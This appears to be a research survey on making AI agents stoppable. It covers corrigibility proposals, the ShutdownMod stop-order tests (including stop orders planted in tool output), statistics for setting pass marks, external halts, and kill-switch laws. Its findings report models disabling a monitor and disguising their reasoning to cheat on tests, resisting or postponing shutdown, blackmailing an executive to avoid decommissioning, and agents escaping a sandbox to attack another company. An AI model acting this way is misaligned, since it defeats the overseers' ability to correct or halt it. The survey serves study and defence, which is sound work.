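Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. The proof assumes that every new agent receives the same five scores unchanged, so it does not show that an agent would preserve them while rewriting itself. The guarantee also applies only to agents that give very little weight to future rewards. The theorem requires the safety margin for low impact to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor. That margin is at most the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times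 the fourth weight, so γ must be below 1/9. A reward two steps away would then count for less than 1/81 of an immediate one, but a coding agent that works through a long task has to give weight to rewards much further ahead. Nayebi acknowledges only that larger weights cannot satisfy the conditions if γ is 1/2 or more, and suggests capping rewards in that case.

Testing can give only limited assurance about an agent whose scores have been altered. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide, for every possible altered agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Checking an agent's behaviour over a fixed number of steps is feasible, so operators could do this after each update.

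Benavoli and colleagues argue for an even stricter ranking, which compares options first by whether the agent obeys the shutdown instruction, and by task value only if there is a tie. No gain in task value can then make up for disobeying. A finite penalty can't guarantee this if a task can be valuable enough. For example, an agent that loses 100 for evading shutdown will obey if evading would gain it 10, but not if evading would gain it 1,000.

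The agent's preference about shutdown must also depend on whether the human asks for it, as in Thorstad's argument, but Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences. Under a strict ranking, the agent may also put any amount of effort into making its shutdown slightly more reliable, a problem that Soares and colleagues identified.

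Benavoli and colleagues suggest that instructions in the system prompt, which the developer or operator writes, should take strict priority over a user's. Language models released in 2025 did not follow this ranking consistently. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

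### The Corrigibility Transformation

Hudson's proposal covers changes to an agent's goal as well as shutdowns, so it applies most directly to rollback. It has two steps. Designers first give the agent a free way to refuse any update that arrives through a designated channel, so that it has no reason to pay for another way to avoid updates. They then reward it as if it had refused, whether or not it did, and add a small bonus for accepting. The new reward for an action a is

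Q(a, refuse) + δ × [1 if the agent accepts updates, otherwise 0]

Q(a, refuse) is the total reward the agent would expect under its original goal if it took the action and refused all updates, and δ is the bonus. In the worked example, with δ = 0.1, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, refuse a shutdown | 10 | 10 |
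| Do the task, accept a shutdown | 7 | 10.1 |
| Disable the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button first, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now does best by carrying out its task, leaving the button alone and accepting any shutdown. The same applies to rollback. An agent that expects 10 from its own continued operation gets 10.1 for accepting a rollback to Monday's version, even if it values that version's results at only 4. Nobody has to estimate the value of Monday's version, as they would to calculate the compensation for utility indifference.

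Hudson proves that the transformed agent performs as well as the original until an update arrives, provided that the same action has the same outcome whichever goal the agent has, and that the original goal does not include preserving itself as an end in itself. The transformed agent accepts an interruption partway through an action. Because it receives its reward before it acts, it gains nothing by deliberately changing its goal or the method that scores it.

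The transformation does not protect the button if the agent gains by removing it. With a gain of 0.1, removing the button and accepting updates is worth 10.2, which is more than 10.1. Hudson acknowledges that the agent has no strict reason to avoid preventing updates when doing so leaves it no worse off, and advises designers to make sure that disrupting the update channel always leaves it worse off. The same advice applies to the rollback mechanism in a self-updating system. An agent might convert its memory to a faster format that Monday's version cannot read, simply to improve its work.

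Hudson also penalises the agent for creating successors that are not corrigible, and sets the penalty high enough to outweigh any gain. The agent can refuse updates to its successors, so it has no reason to avoid making them corrigible. The proof assumes a known list of actions that create incorrigible agents. As an approximation, Hudson suggests listing actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal, but this list would omit a coding agent's writing an ordinary script to restart itself after a stop.

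Hudson tested the transformation in two grid games. In one, the agent was supposed to disable an unauthorised shutdown signal but leave the authorised one working. The transformation usually produced this behaviour, and the alternatives, including a fixed reward for accepting updates and a rule that forced acceptance, almost never did. In the other, the transformed agent behaved most like the intended policy, though an agent given a large reward for accepting updates did about as well.

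A third experiment gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models knew that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4% of runs if their goal was to pass the tests, and in 1.0% if Hudson described the transformed goal to them instead. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%.

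The models still tried to cheat in 92.2% of runs, so they had become willing to accept a shutdown without becoming better behaved. The experiment also changed the models' instructions but not their training. Hudson did not compare the transformation with a simple instruction to leave the monitor alone. That instruction might have worked equally well, because clear instructions strongly affected most models in earlier shutdown tests.

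### Comparing the proposals

The table assumes that each design works as intended at launch and that no later update has changed the relevant reward, preference or learning rule.

| Proposal | Shutdown | Rollback | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Removes the reason to pay for resistance, but not to remove the button for a gain | Works if the compensation matches the loss | May create subagents that ignore stop orders |
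| Causal indifference | Keeps the ability to stop, but may leave people uninformed | Could work if designers treat rollback as another instruction to prepare for | Avoids subagents that would prevent a shutdown |
| Safely interruptible learning | Prevents the agent from learning to avoid overrides of its actions | Not covered | Not covered |
| Uncertainty about the goal | Gives a reason to defer while the agent is less reliable than the human | Same reason, which weakens as the agent learns | Depends on whether successors keep the uncertainty |
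| No preference about run length | Removes the reason to pay for a longer run; trained models still interfere in some cases | Not covered if the run continues under another version | Not covered by the definition |
| Ranked objectives | Strong guarantee for single decisions if the scores are accurate; very short-sighted agents only over many steps | Covers the stop before a rollback, but not replacement itself | Assumes that successors receive the same scores |
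| Corrigibility Transformation | Makes acceptance the best choice if disrupting the channel has a cost | Covered directly, through designated channels | Covered if designers can list the actions that create incorrigible agents |

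## Testing whether a system stops when told

An assessor can test an agent of any design by giving it a stop order in the middle of a task and recording what it does next. The two error rates that matter are how often the agent carries on after a genuine order and how often it obeys an unauthorised one. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in seven language models.

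### How ShutdownMod works

The method turns a record of an agent at work into a stop test:

1. The testers record an agent's replies and the results of its commands, or take an existing recording.
2. They cut the recording off at a random point and insert a stop request.
3. They give this shortened history to the model under test. It can stop, postpone the stop, refuse, or ask for a signature check and then decide.
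4. A program classifies the reply. Postponing, refusing or issuing more task commands counts as non-compliance.

The signature check guards against fake stop requests, which could appear in any text the agent reads. Before a request arrives, the model receives a short code that identifies the trusted operator's digital key. The check then tests whether the request was signed with that key.

The tests used 50 software faults from SWE-bench Verified, 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions from SWE-chat, which developers recorded while working with a coding agent. The six requests were a plain instruction to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. Each model received each request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

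### What the models did

The table shows how often each model failed to comply.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
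| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

These figures leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the task, such as empty or malformed ones. Counting these replies as failures too raises the overall rates to 3.2%, 9.7% and 3.3%. An empty reply does no harm by itself, but in live use the software running the agent would normally prompt it again, so the higher figures also matter to operators.

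The results also depended on the wording and timing of the request. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain instructions to stop but 1.0% of task cancellations. On Terminal-Bench, its failure rate fell from 21.6% in the first tenth of the recording to 2.9% in the last tenth. DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% to 6.1% over the same interval. A tester who used a single request at a single point could miss most of this variation.

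Refusals and postponements made up only 17% of the failures to stop on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench. In most of the other cases, the agent issued its next command, so a monitor that checks only for refusals would miss them.

Biyani and colleagues used another model to sort the reasons agents gave for not stopping. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (38.6% of failures), although few of these agents used the signature check. On SWE-chat, the most common was that the task came first (25.8%). On SWE-bench, about half gave no reason, and 14.4% said they had nearly finished. Kimi sometimes read the budget warning as a reason to hurry. The agents' stated reasons may not be why they carried on.

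In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures with a labelled reason, the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. This looks more like confusion about the controls than resistance, and clearer instructions might fix it. Doubt about who sent the request can't explain most of the SWE-chat failures, because in 60.8% of them the agent had already received confirmation that the request was genuine.

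### Unsigned and unauthorised requests

Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests in which the stop request arrived as ordinary text. Fable 5's non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench was 23.0% in these tests, compared with 0% when it could check the signature. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because the unsigned tests counted replies with no clear decision as failures. The next table counts these replies as failures in both cases. Its last column shows how often each model obeyed a stop order that it should have ignored because the testers had planted it in a file or database result.

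| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Planted orders obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

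A model that can't check where a stop order came from will either ignore some genuine orders or obey fake ones, depending on how suspicious it is. Gemini obeyed nearly every genuine order, so an assessor who measured only compliance would have ranked it near the top, but it also obeyed most of the fake orders that had been planted. Fable 5 and Qwen ignored almost all the planted orders but also many genuine ones.

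A signature check should help with both errors, and six of the seven models stopped more often when they had one. DeepSeek was the exception, mainly because a fifth of its replies registered no decision. We still don't know whether the check also protects against fake orders, because every request in the main tests had a valid signature and the models had no way to check the planted orders. An assessor should therefore add requests with forged signatures.

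### What replayed tests leave out

In a replayed test, no live task is running and the controller blocks the model's commands, so a decision to stop does not show that any process would have ended. All the tasks involved software, and OpenAI has already released a successor, GPT-6 Astra, to at least one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The tests also begin when the request to stop arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score, although it would fail Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition. Testing for such manipulation requires a setting in which the agent can influence the operator's decision. Perez describes one such experiment by Anthropic, in which leading models in a simulated company faced decommissioning and blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs.

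A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. For the SWE-chat histories, the average estimate rose from 0.43 before the stop request to 0.79 after it. For the two benchmarks, it was above 0.9 throughout. Using recordings of real work therefore makes a test harder to recognise, but the stop request makes it easier again. Because the estimates came from other models, they do not show what the tested models had noticed.

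### Earlier experiments and other tests from 2026

In the best-known earlier experiment, Schlatter and colleagues gave maths problems to thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction was worded to take priority over all others.

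The Google DeepMind researchers who ran the follow-up blame unclear instructions, which probably explain much of the resistance. But an operator in an emergency may not have time to write a careful instruction, so a system that stops only when the wording is perfect is still unsafe. Unclear wording also explains the failures in ShutdownMod less well, because most of the requests there told the agent outright to stop.

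A system's response to a stop order can also depend on where the order appears. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) had agents carry out a routine server check and sent a halt order after their first or second command. When the order appeared at the end of a command's output, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned it. When it appeared as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time. Neither model stopped in any of the 40 runs, and on average they ran about 2.5 more commands, most of the remaining task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs even when the order was in the output. These are older models, but the results are a reason for testers to send the order through the same channel that operators will use.

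Several other evaluations from 2026 cover related behaviour, but none of them can replace a stop test:

- Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, put 24 models through 904 scenarios, of which 103 concern corrigibility, including responses to shutdown or modification. A language model scores each conversation from 1 to 5. Its scores agreed well with those of human raters, but the two often disagreed about which fault they had seen.
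- *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model whether a company should replace an AI system, casting it as the current system, the replacement or a neutral adviser. This measures what the model recommends, which may differ from what it would do.
- *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests how six models cope when a user interrupts a long web task to correct or change the goal. An agent could do this well and still ignore an order to stop altogether.
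- Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. This matters if one agent has to pass on a stop order to another.

### Setting a pass mark

If a system ignores a stop order with probability p, the chance that it passes all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1% and n is 300, this chance is about 4.9%, so about 300 passes in a row are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, n passes in a row show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

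A strict pass mark will also reject some good systems. A system that ignores only 0.1% of stop orders has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 tests. The team could instead run 473 tests and allow one failure, which supports the same claim about the 1% rate and would reject this system only about 8% of the time. The team must choose the rule before testing. If it repeats the 300 tests until the system passes, a system with a 1% failure rate has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

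Whether a 1% rate of failing to stop is low enough depends partly on how many copies of the system are running. If 100 copies receive a stop order and each independently has a 1% chance of failing to stop, there is about a 63% chance that at least one keeps running.

The calculation assumes independent tests, but repeated tests on the same task are not independent. If something about a task leads the agent to ignore one stop request, it may well ignore the next one too. DeepSeek failed 3.6% of 3,000 tests on SWE-bench. If these had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.9% to 4.3%. Biyani and colleagues accounted for the tests coming from only 50 tasks and got an interval from 1.5% to 6.2%, which is as wide as about 240 independent tests would give.

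Fable 5 had no failures in 3,000 tests on Terminal-Bench, 60 on each of 50 tasks. If the tests were independent, its failure rate would be below about 0.1%. If all 60 tests on a task always gave the same result, there would in effect be only 50 tests, and the rate could be as high as 5.8%. The right limit is somewhere in between. To run 300 independent tests, a team needs about 300 different tasks, each tested once, and the tasks should resemble the system's real work. To make the same claim about each of six kinds of request, it needs about 1,800 tasks.

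Testing also needs a pass mark for false stops. Qwen ignored all 32 planted orders, but that result would be consistent with a false-stop rate of up to about 9% even if the tests were independent.

### Retesting after updates

A test result applies only to the version tested. Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models a plain, unsigned instruction to stop on 50 SWE-bench tasks. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to comply in 44% of tests, while its Opus 5 always complied. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 failed in 16% and the later Kimi K3 in 4%. In a related test of whether models go beyond their authorised target, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

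A self-updating system can change how it responds to stop orders even when the model stays the same. For example, it might save a note that interruptions during a software release are usually false alarms. Testers therefore need to test the whole system, with its current memory, skills and instructions loaded, instead of the model alone. Replayed tests suit this well because operators can build them from the system's own recent sessions.

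This much testing is manageable if updates are not too frequent. At about Composer's rate of five new versions a day, 300 tests per version come to 1,500 a day, and most replayed tests need only one or two replies from the model. A system that writes a new note every few minutes can't have a full test each time. Its operators could run the full test at regular intervals and after any change to the weights, standing instructions, stop controls or update procedure. For smaller changes, they could run about 30 tests. Passing all 30 would rule out only failure rates above about 10%, but 30 tests would almost certainly catch a rate like Sonnet 5's.

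Operators should run the tests on a copy of the system and discard whatever the copy stores. Otherwise the system may save notes about the tests and learn to recognise them. Operators should also keep some stop tests out of the update gate, since later updates can adapt to any test the gate reuses.

### Testing the external halt separately

A compliance test shows whether a model stops when instructed, but not whether operators can halt the system if the model doesn't comply. Perez points out that an instruction, however firm, is only one of the inputs that affect the model's output, whereas the program that runs the model is conventional software. Operators can halt that program by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model's output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build shutdown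 mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop.

Munirathinam compared the two approaches in six models. When a halt order appeared in a tool's output, the models stopped by themselves in 28 of 120 runs. A separate program that checked for the order and ended the agent's loop stopped all 120. That result follows from the design, so it mainly shows that the program worked without faults. The program has no effect on anything the agent has started outside the loop. If outsiders can write the halt order into a tool's output, they can stop the agent too. No false stops occurred in 60 runs without a halt order, but the tool output in those runs was harmless.

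An external halt can also appear to work when it has not. AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026) warns that a screen may show a task as cancelled while sub-agents and background commands keep running. It recommends checking that delegated work has ended, that the operating system has closed every related process, and that storage rejects late changes. Testers should also measure how long stopping takes. In 2026, OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop an agent that had reached the internet from a training sandbox (Stan, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, 2026). The agent's score on a compliance test would not have predicted that delay.

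One way to test the external halt is to replace the model with a simple program that ignores every request, order a halt, and check that everything stops and stays stopped. If it does, the halt doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. A model that ignores 1% of stop orders and an external halt that fails 1% of the time will both fail in one case in 10,000 if the failures are independent. They may not be independent in a self-updating system, because an update that rewrites the code around the model could weaken both at once.

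## Deciding who may order a stop, and what the law requires

An external halt can pass every test and still go unused in an emergency. The person who sees the danger may have no access to the switch, and the person with access may lack the authority to use it or have a reason not to. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who considers a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" to build but doubts that companies would use one, because a shutdown would harm their operations and competitive position.

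### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that any arrangement for stopping a dangerous system has to answer four questions:

1. What can people interrupt, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects?
2. Who may order the interruption, and over whose objection?
3. What evidence is enough to justify it?
4. Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

An escalator is simple to stop. Anyone may press the button, which stops the whole machine, and the hazard is visible and takes no expertise to recognise. An AI agent that depends on several companies is harder to stop.

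Suppose a retailer uses an agent to order stock. A model provider runs the language model, and a cloud host runs the server with the program that calls the model. The retailer, as the deployer, holds the agent's passwords and skill library. The agent has stored a skill that splits large orders into ones small enough not to need a manager's approval.

| | Model provider | Cloud host | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
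| What it can interrupt | The model's replies to this customer | The server that runs the agent's program | The agent's access to suppliers and bank accounts |
| What may carry on | Orders already issued, and the program, which may call another model | A copy of the program on another server | Orders already placed, and the program, which may try another route |
| Source of its authority | Its contract with the retailer | Its contract with the retailer | Its own managers |
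| What it can observe | The text sent to the model | Computing load and network traffic | Orders, invoices and the approval limit |

The retailer has the best evidence that something is wrong, but it cannot shut down everything without the other two companies. None of these halts removes the stored skill. The sequence of steps also matters, because shutting down the server abruptly could destroy the record of which orders are pending. It would be safer to withdraw the payment passwords, copy the records, stop the program and then cancel the pending orders.

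The power to order a stop and the right to ask for one can belong to different people. After a 2012 fire at a refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. The retailer could similarly let any clerk or supplier alert a duty officer, who can withdraw the passwords immediately.

Sometimes an outsider notices a problem before the developer does. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a security test, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

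Someone must also be responsible for keeping a halted system halted. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes set to hold it without the air brakes. Firefighters who came to put out a locomotive fire shut down the engine, as railway instructions directed, which cut off the air supply to the brakes. The train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. A comparable danger for an AI agent is a recovery service that automatically restarts any program that stops.

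### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, to study what happens in practice. Its May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his classification rules and had two language models classify the other 1,400 independently, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. He settled their disagreements using rules fixed in advance and his own judgement. After he excluded cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

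In 972 of these incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies decided on 76 themselves, agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and 34 were cutoffs by platforms or cloud providers.

Perez then asked what would have made a stop possible in the other 972 cases. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the remaining 632, either nobody had the legal authority to require a stop or the technical means did not exist.

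| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

Among systems that acted with little supervision, the technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles or robots, so the study provides little evidence about the coding agents discussed here.

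The 80% figure does not measure how often people fail to stop AI systems in general, because the database collects things that went wrong and seldom includes stops that prevented harm. Perez also did not count withdrawing a system after the harm was complete as a stop. A fatal car crash that takes a few seconds therefore counts as "no stop", even if the manufacturer withdraws the software the next day.

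The classification is also uncertain. The two models agreed in 80% of cases on what, if anything, stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, he changed the classification of five.

The finding that legal authority was usually missing depends heavily on one rule. Under Perez's instructions, deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms counted as a legal gap, although he acknowledges that no reliable technical screening for such content exists. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Excluding those cases would reduce the legal share from 80% to 67%, and counting them as technical would reduce it to 41%. Even 41% is about twice the share for physical harms, so the difference between types of harm is better supported than the overall figure.

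### What forty laws and policies require

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding stop requirement: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two South Korean Acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU, Vietnamese and older South Korean laws provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or its use. California's law, for example, makes a provider revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, but the system can keep running for everyone else.

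According to Perez, the most complete division of responsibilities is in Vietnam's law, which has been in force since March 2026. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension.

None of the forty provides for stopping a system at several sites at once or sets the order in which companies should act. The EU's AI Act sets out whom each company must notify, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

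The rules on preserving evidence are almost as limited. One of the Chinese measures requires a provider that stops a service because of a major security threat to store the relevant records. No law in the survey specifies what else to preserve, such as the version that was running. None specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

Company policies do not fill these gaps. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying development or withholding a release in some circumstances, but not for stopping a model that is already running.

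### The EU's AI Act

The Act's rules on stopping apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions or critical infrastructure. An ordinary coding agent would usually not be covered. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider must build a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can use a stop button or similar procedure to bring it "to a halt in a safe state", but the Act does not define a safe state.

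Under Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, a deployer must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, for example to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. The deployer decides for itself whether it has such a reason, often without being able to inspect the model. Under Article 20, a provider that suspects its system breaks the rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. National authorities can order a withdrawal or recall, but the Act gives no public authority the power to use the stop button.

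Article 12 of the Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Self-updating systems may need a longer period, since a harmful skill can sit in a library for more than six months before anything calls it.

Two provisions of the EU AI Act deal with systems that continue to learn after release. Article 15(4) requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning. High-risk systems must pass an assessment before release, and Article 43(4) normally requires a new one after a substantial modification. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and documented it in the original assessment.

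Unplanned changes could also shift responsibility. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, and Perez warns that this company may be less able to stop the system. The Act does not specify who counts as having made the modification when a system changes itself. Companies that share a self-updating system should settle this in their contracts.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postpones sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections contain the rules on stop buttons, logs and suspension by deployers. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems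 and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

General-purpose models, such as the one behind the retailer's agent, come under separate rules. Article 93 lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Approving later changes in advance

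The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the idea in Article 43(4). A manufacturer normally needs the agency's authorisation before making a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA's guidance for AI devices asks for three things:

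- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. For example, a plan might let a program that detects fractures retrain on images from new X-ray machines, and let the retrained version go live if it still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set. A version that also looks for tumours would need a new application, however accurate it was.

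The limit should be measured against the version the regulator approved. If the plan instead let each update lower the fracture detection rate by one percentage point from the previous version, ten updates could reduce it from 97% to 87%.

A plan of this kind amounts to regulatory approval of an update gate. It suits a system whose changes are predictable, such as regular retraining on one kind of image. It would be much harder to write for an agent that invents new skills, because the manufacturer could not describe those skills in advance. The plan also does not specify who may stop the device if an approved change causes harm.

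### South Korea's emergency shutdown

Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, user or provider to activate an "emergency shutdown" if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

However, the Act does not require anyone to build the shutdown function. The science minister may only recommend it. An agency could therefore order a shutdown that the company cannot carry out, and two agencies could give conflicting orders because the Act puts neither in charge.

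South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does not solve this, because the minister can order a company to end a violation of its safety duties only after an investigation. The law also funds research into how to implement the emergency shutdown in the older Act.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and other US law

No US law gives a public authority a dedicated power to halt a running AI system, though California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report certain incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

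The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create such a power by amending the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, depending on how serious the incident was.

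In Perez's reading, the bill would require developers to preserve the model's weights and operating data when they carry out a stop. The Secretary would also have to consider whether to require that developers be able to move dependent operations to a backup or "an earlier version", which comes close to a rollback requirement. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days, but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

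The bill does not limit how long an order can last, set conditions for resuming service, or cover companies that supply computing power. It would also allow intervention only after a defined incident, which may be too late if the harm is fast or irreversible.

Hall reported that the bill was still in committee in mid-September. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the newly elected Congress takes office. If Congress does not pass it by then, the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

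Company law may already require directors to ask about these controls. In Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, directors can be liable if they act in bad faith by failing to set up any reasonable system for reporting critical risks to the board. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that this duty extends to systems that modify themselves. Directors would be at most risk of liability if advisers had warned them that the system could release its own code changes without human approval, or could not keep unalterable logs, and they went ahead anyway. No court has yet applied the duty to such systems. Delaware's courts dismissed a similar claim about a cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds because the shareholders had not alleged specific facts showing bad faith.

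### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

The most prominent government-ordered stop relied on a law written for a different purpose. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of security specialists had access to Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites.

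Anthropic had the technical means to stop the service, but the government's authority to order this was open to dispute. The government did not publish the order or state its legal basis. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the filters. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. No independent body had the job of deciding who was right.

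To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method, and the government checked it. Access then returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. These were sensible conditions for resuming service, but no law required them.

Aviation has a more settled procedure. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two fatal crashes, without setting a date for its return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrective work each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

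Permission to restart a self-updating system should also name an exact version and state whether the system may continue to update itself. Suppose the retailer fixes its ordering agent, tests it and gets permission to restart it. If the agent then commits five updates, it is running a version that the tests did not cover. The retailer could instead restart the agent with updates switched off and allow them again after a trial period.

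### The case against broad stop powers

A broad stop can harm people who have nothing to do with the danger. The Fable 5 order was directed at foreign nationals, but it cut off every customer, including the specialists who were using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems. A mistaken stop does more harm the more a society relies on the service. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about businesses that would depend on systems covered by the Kill Switch bill.

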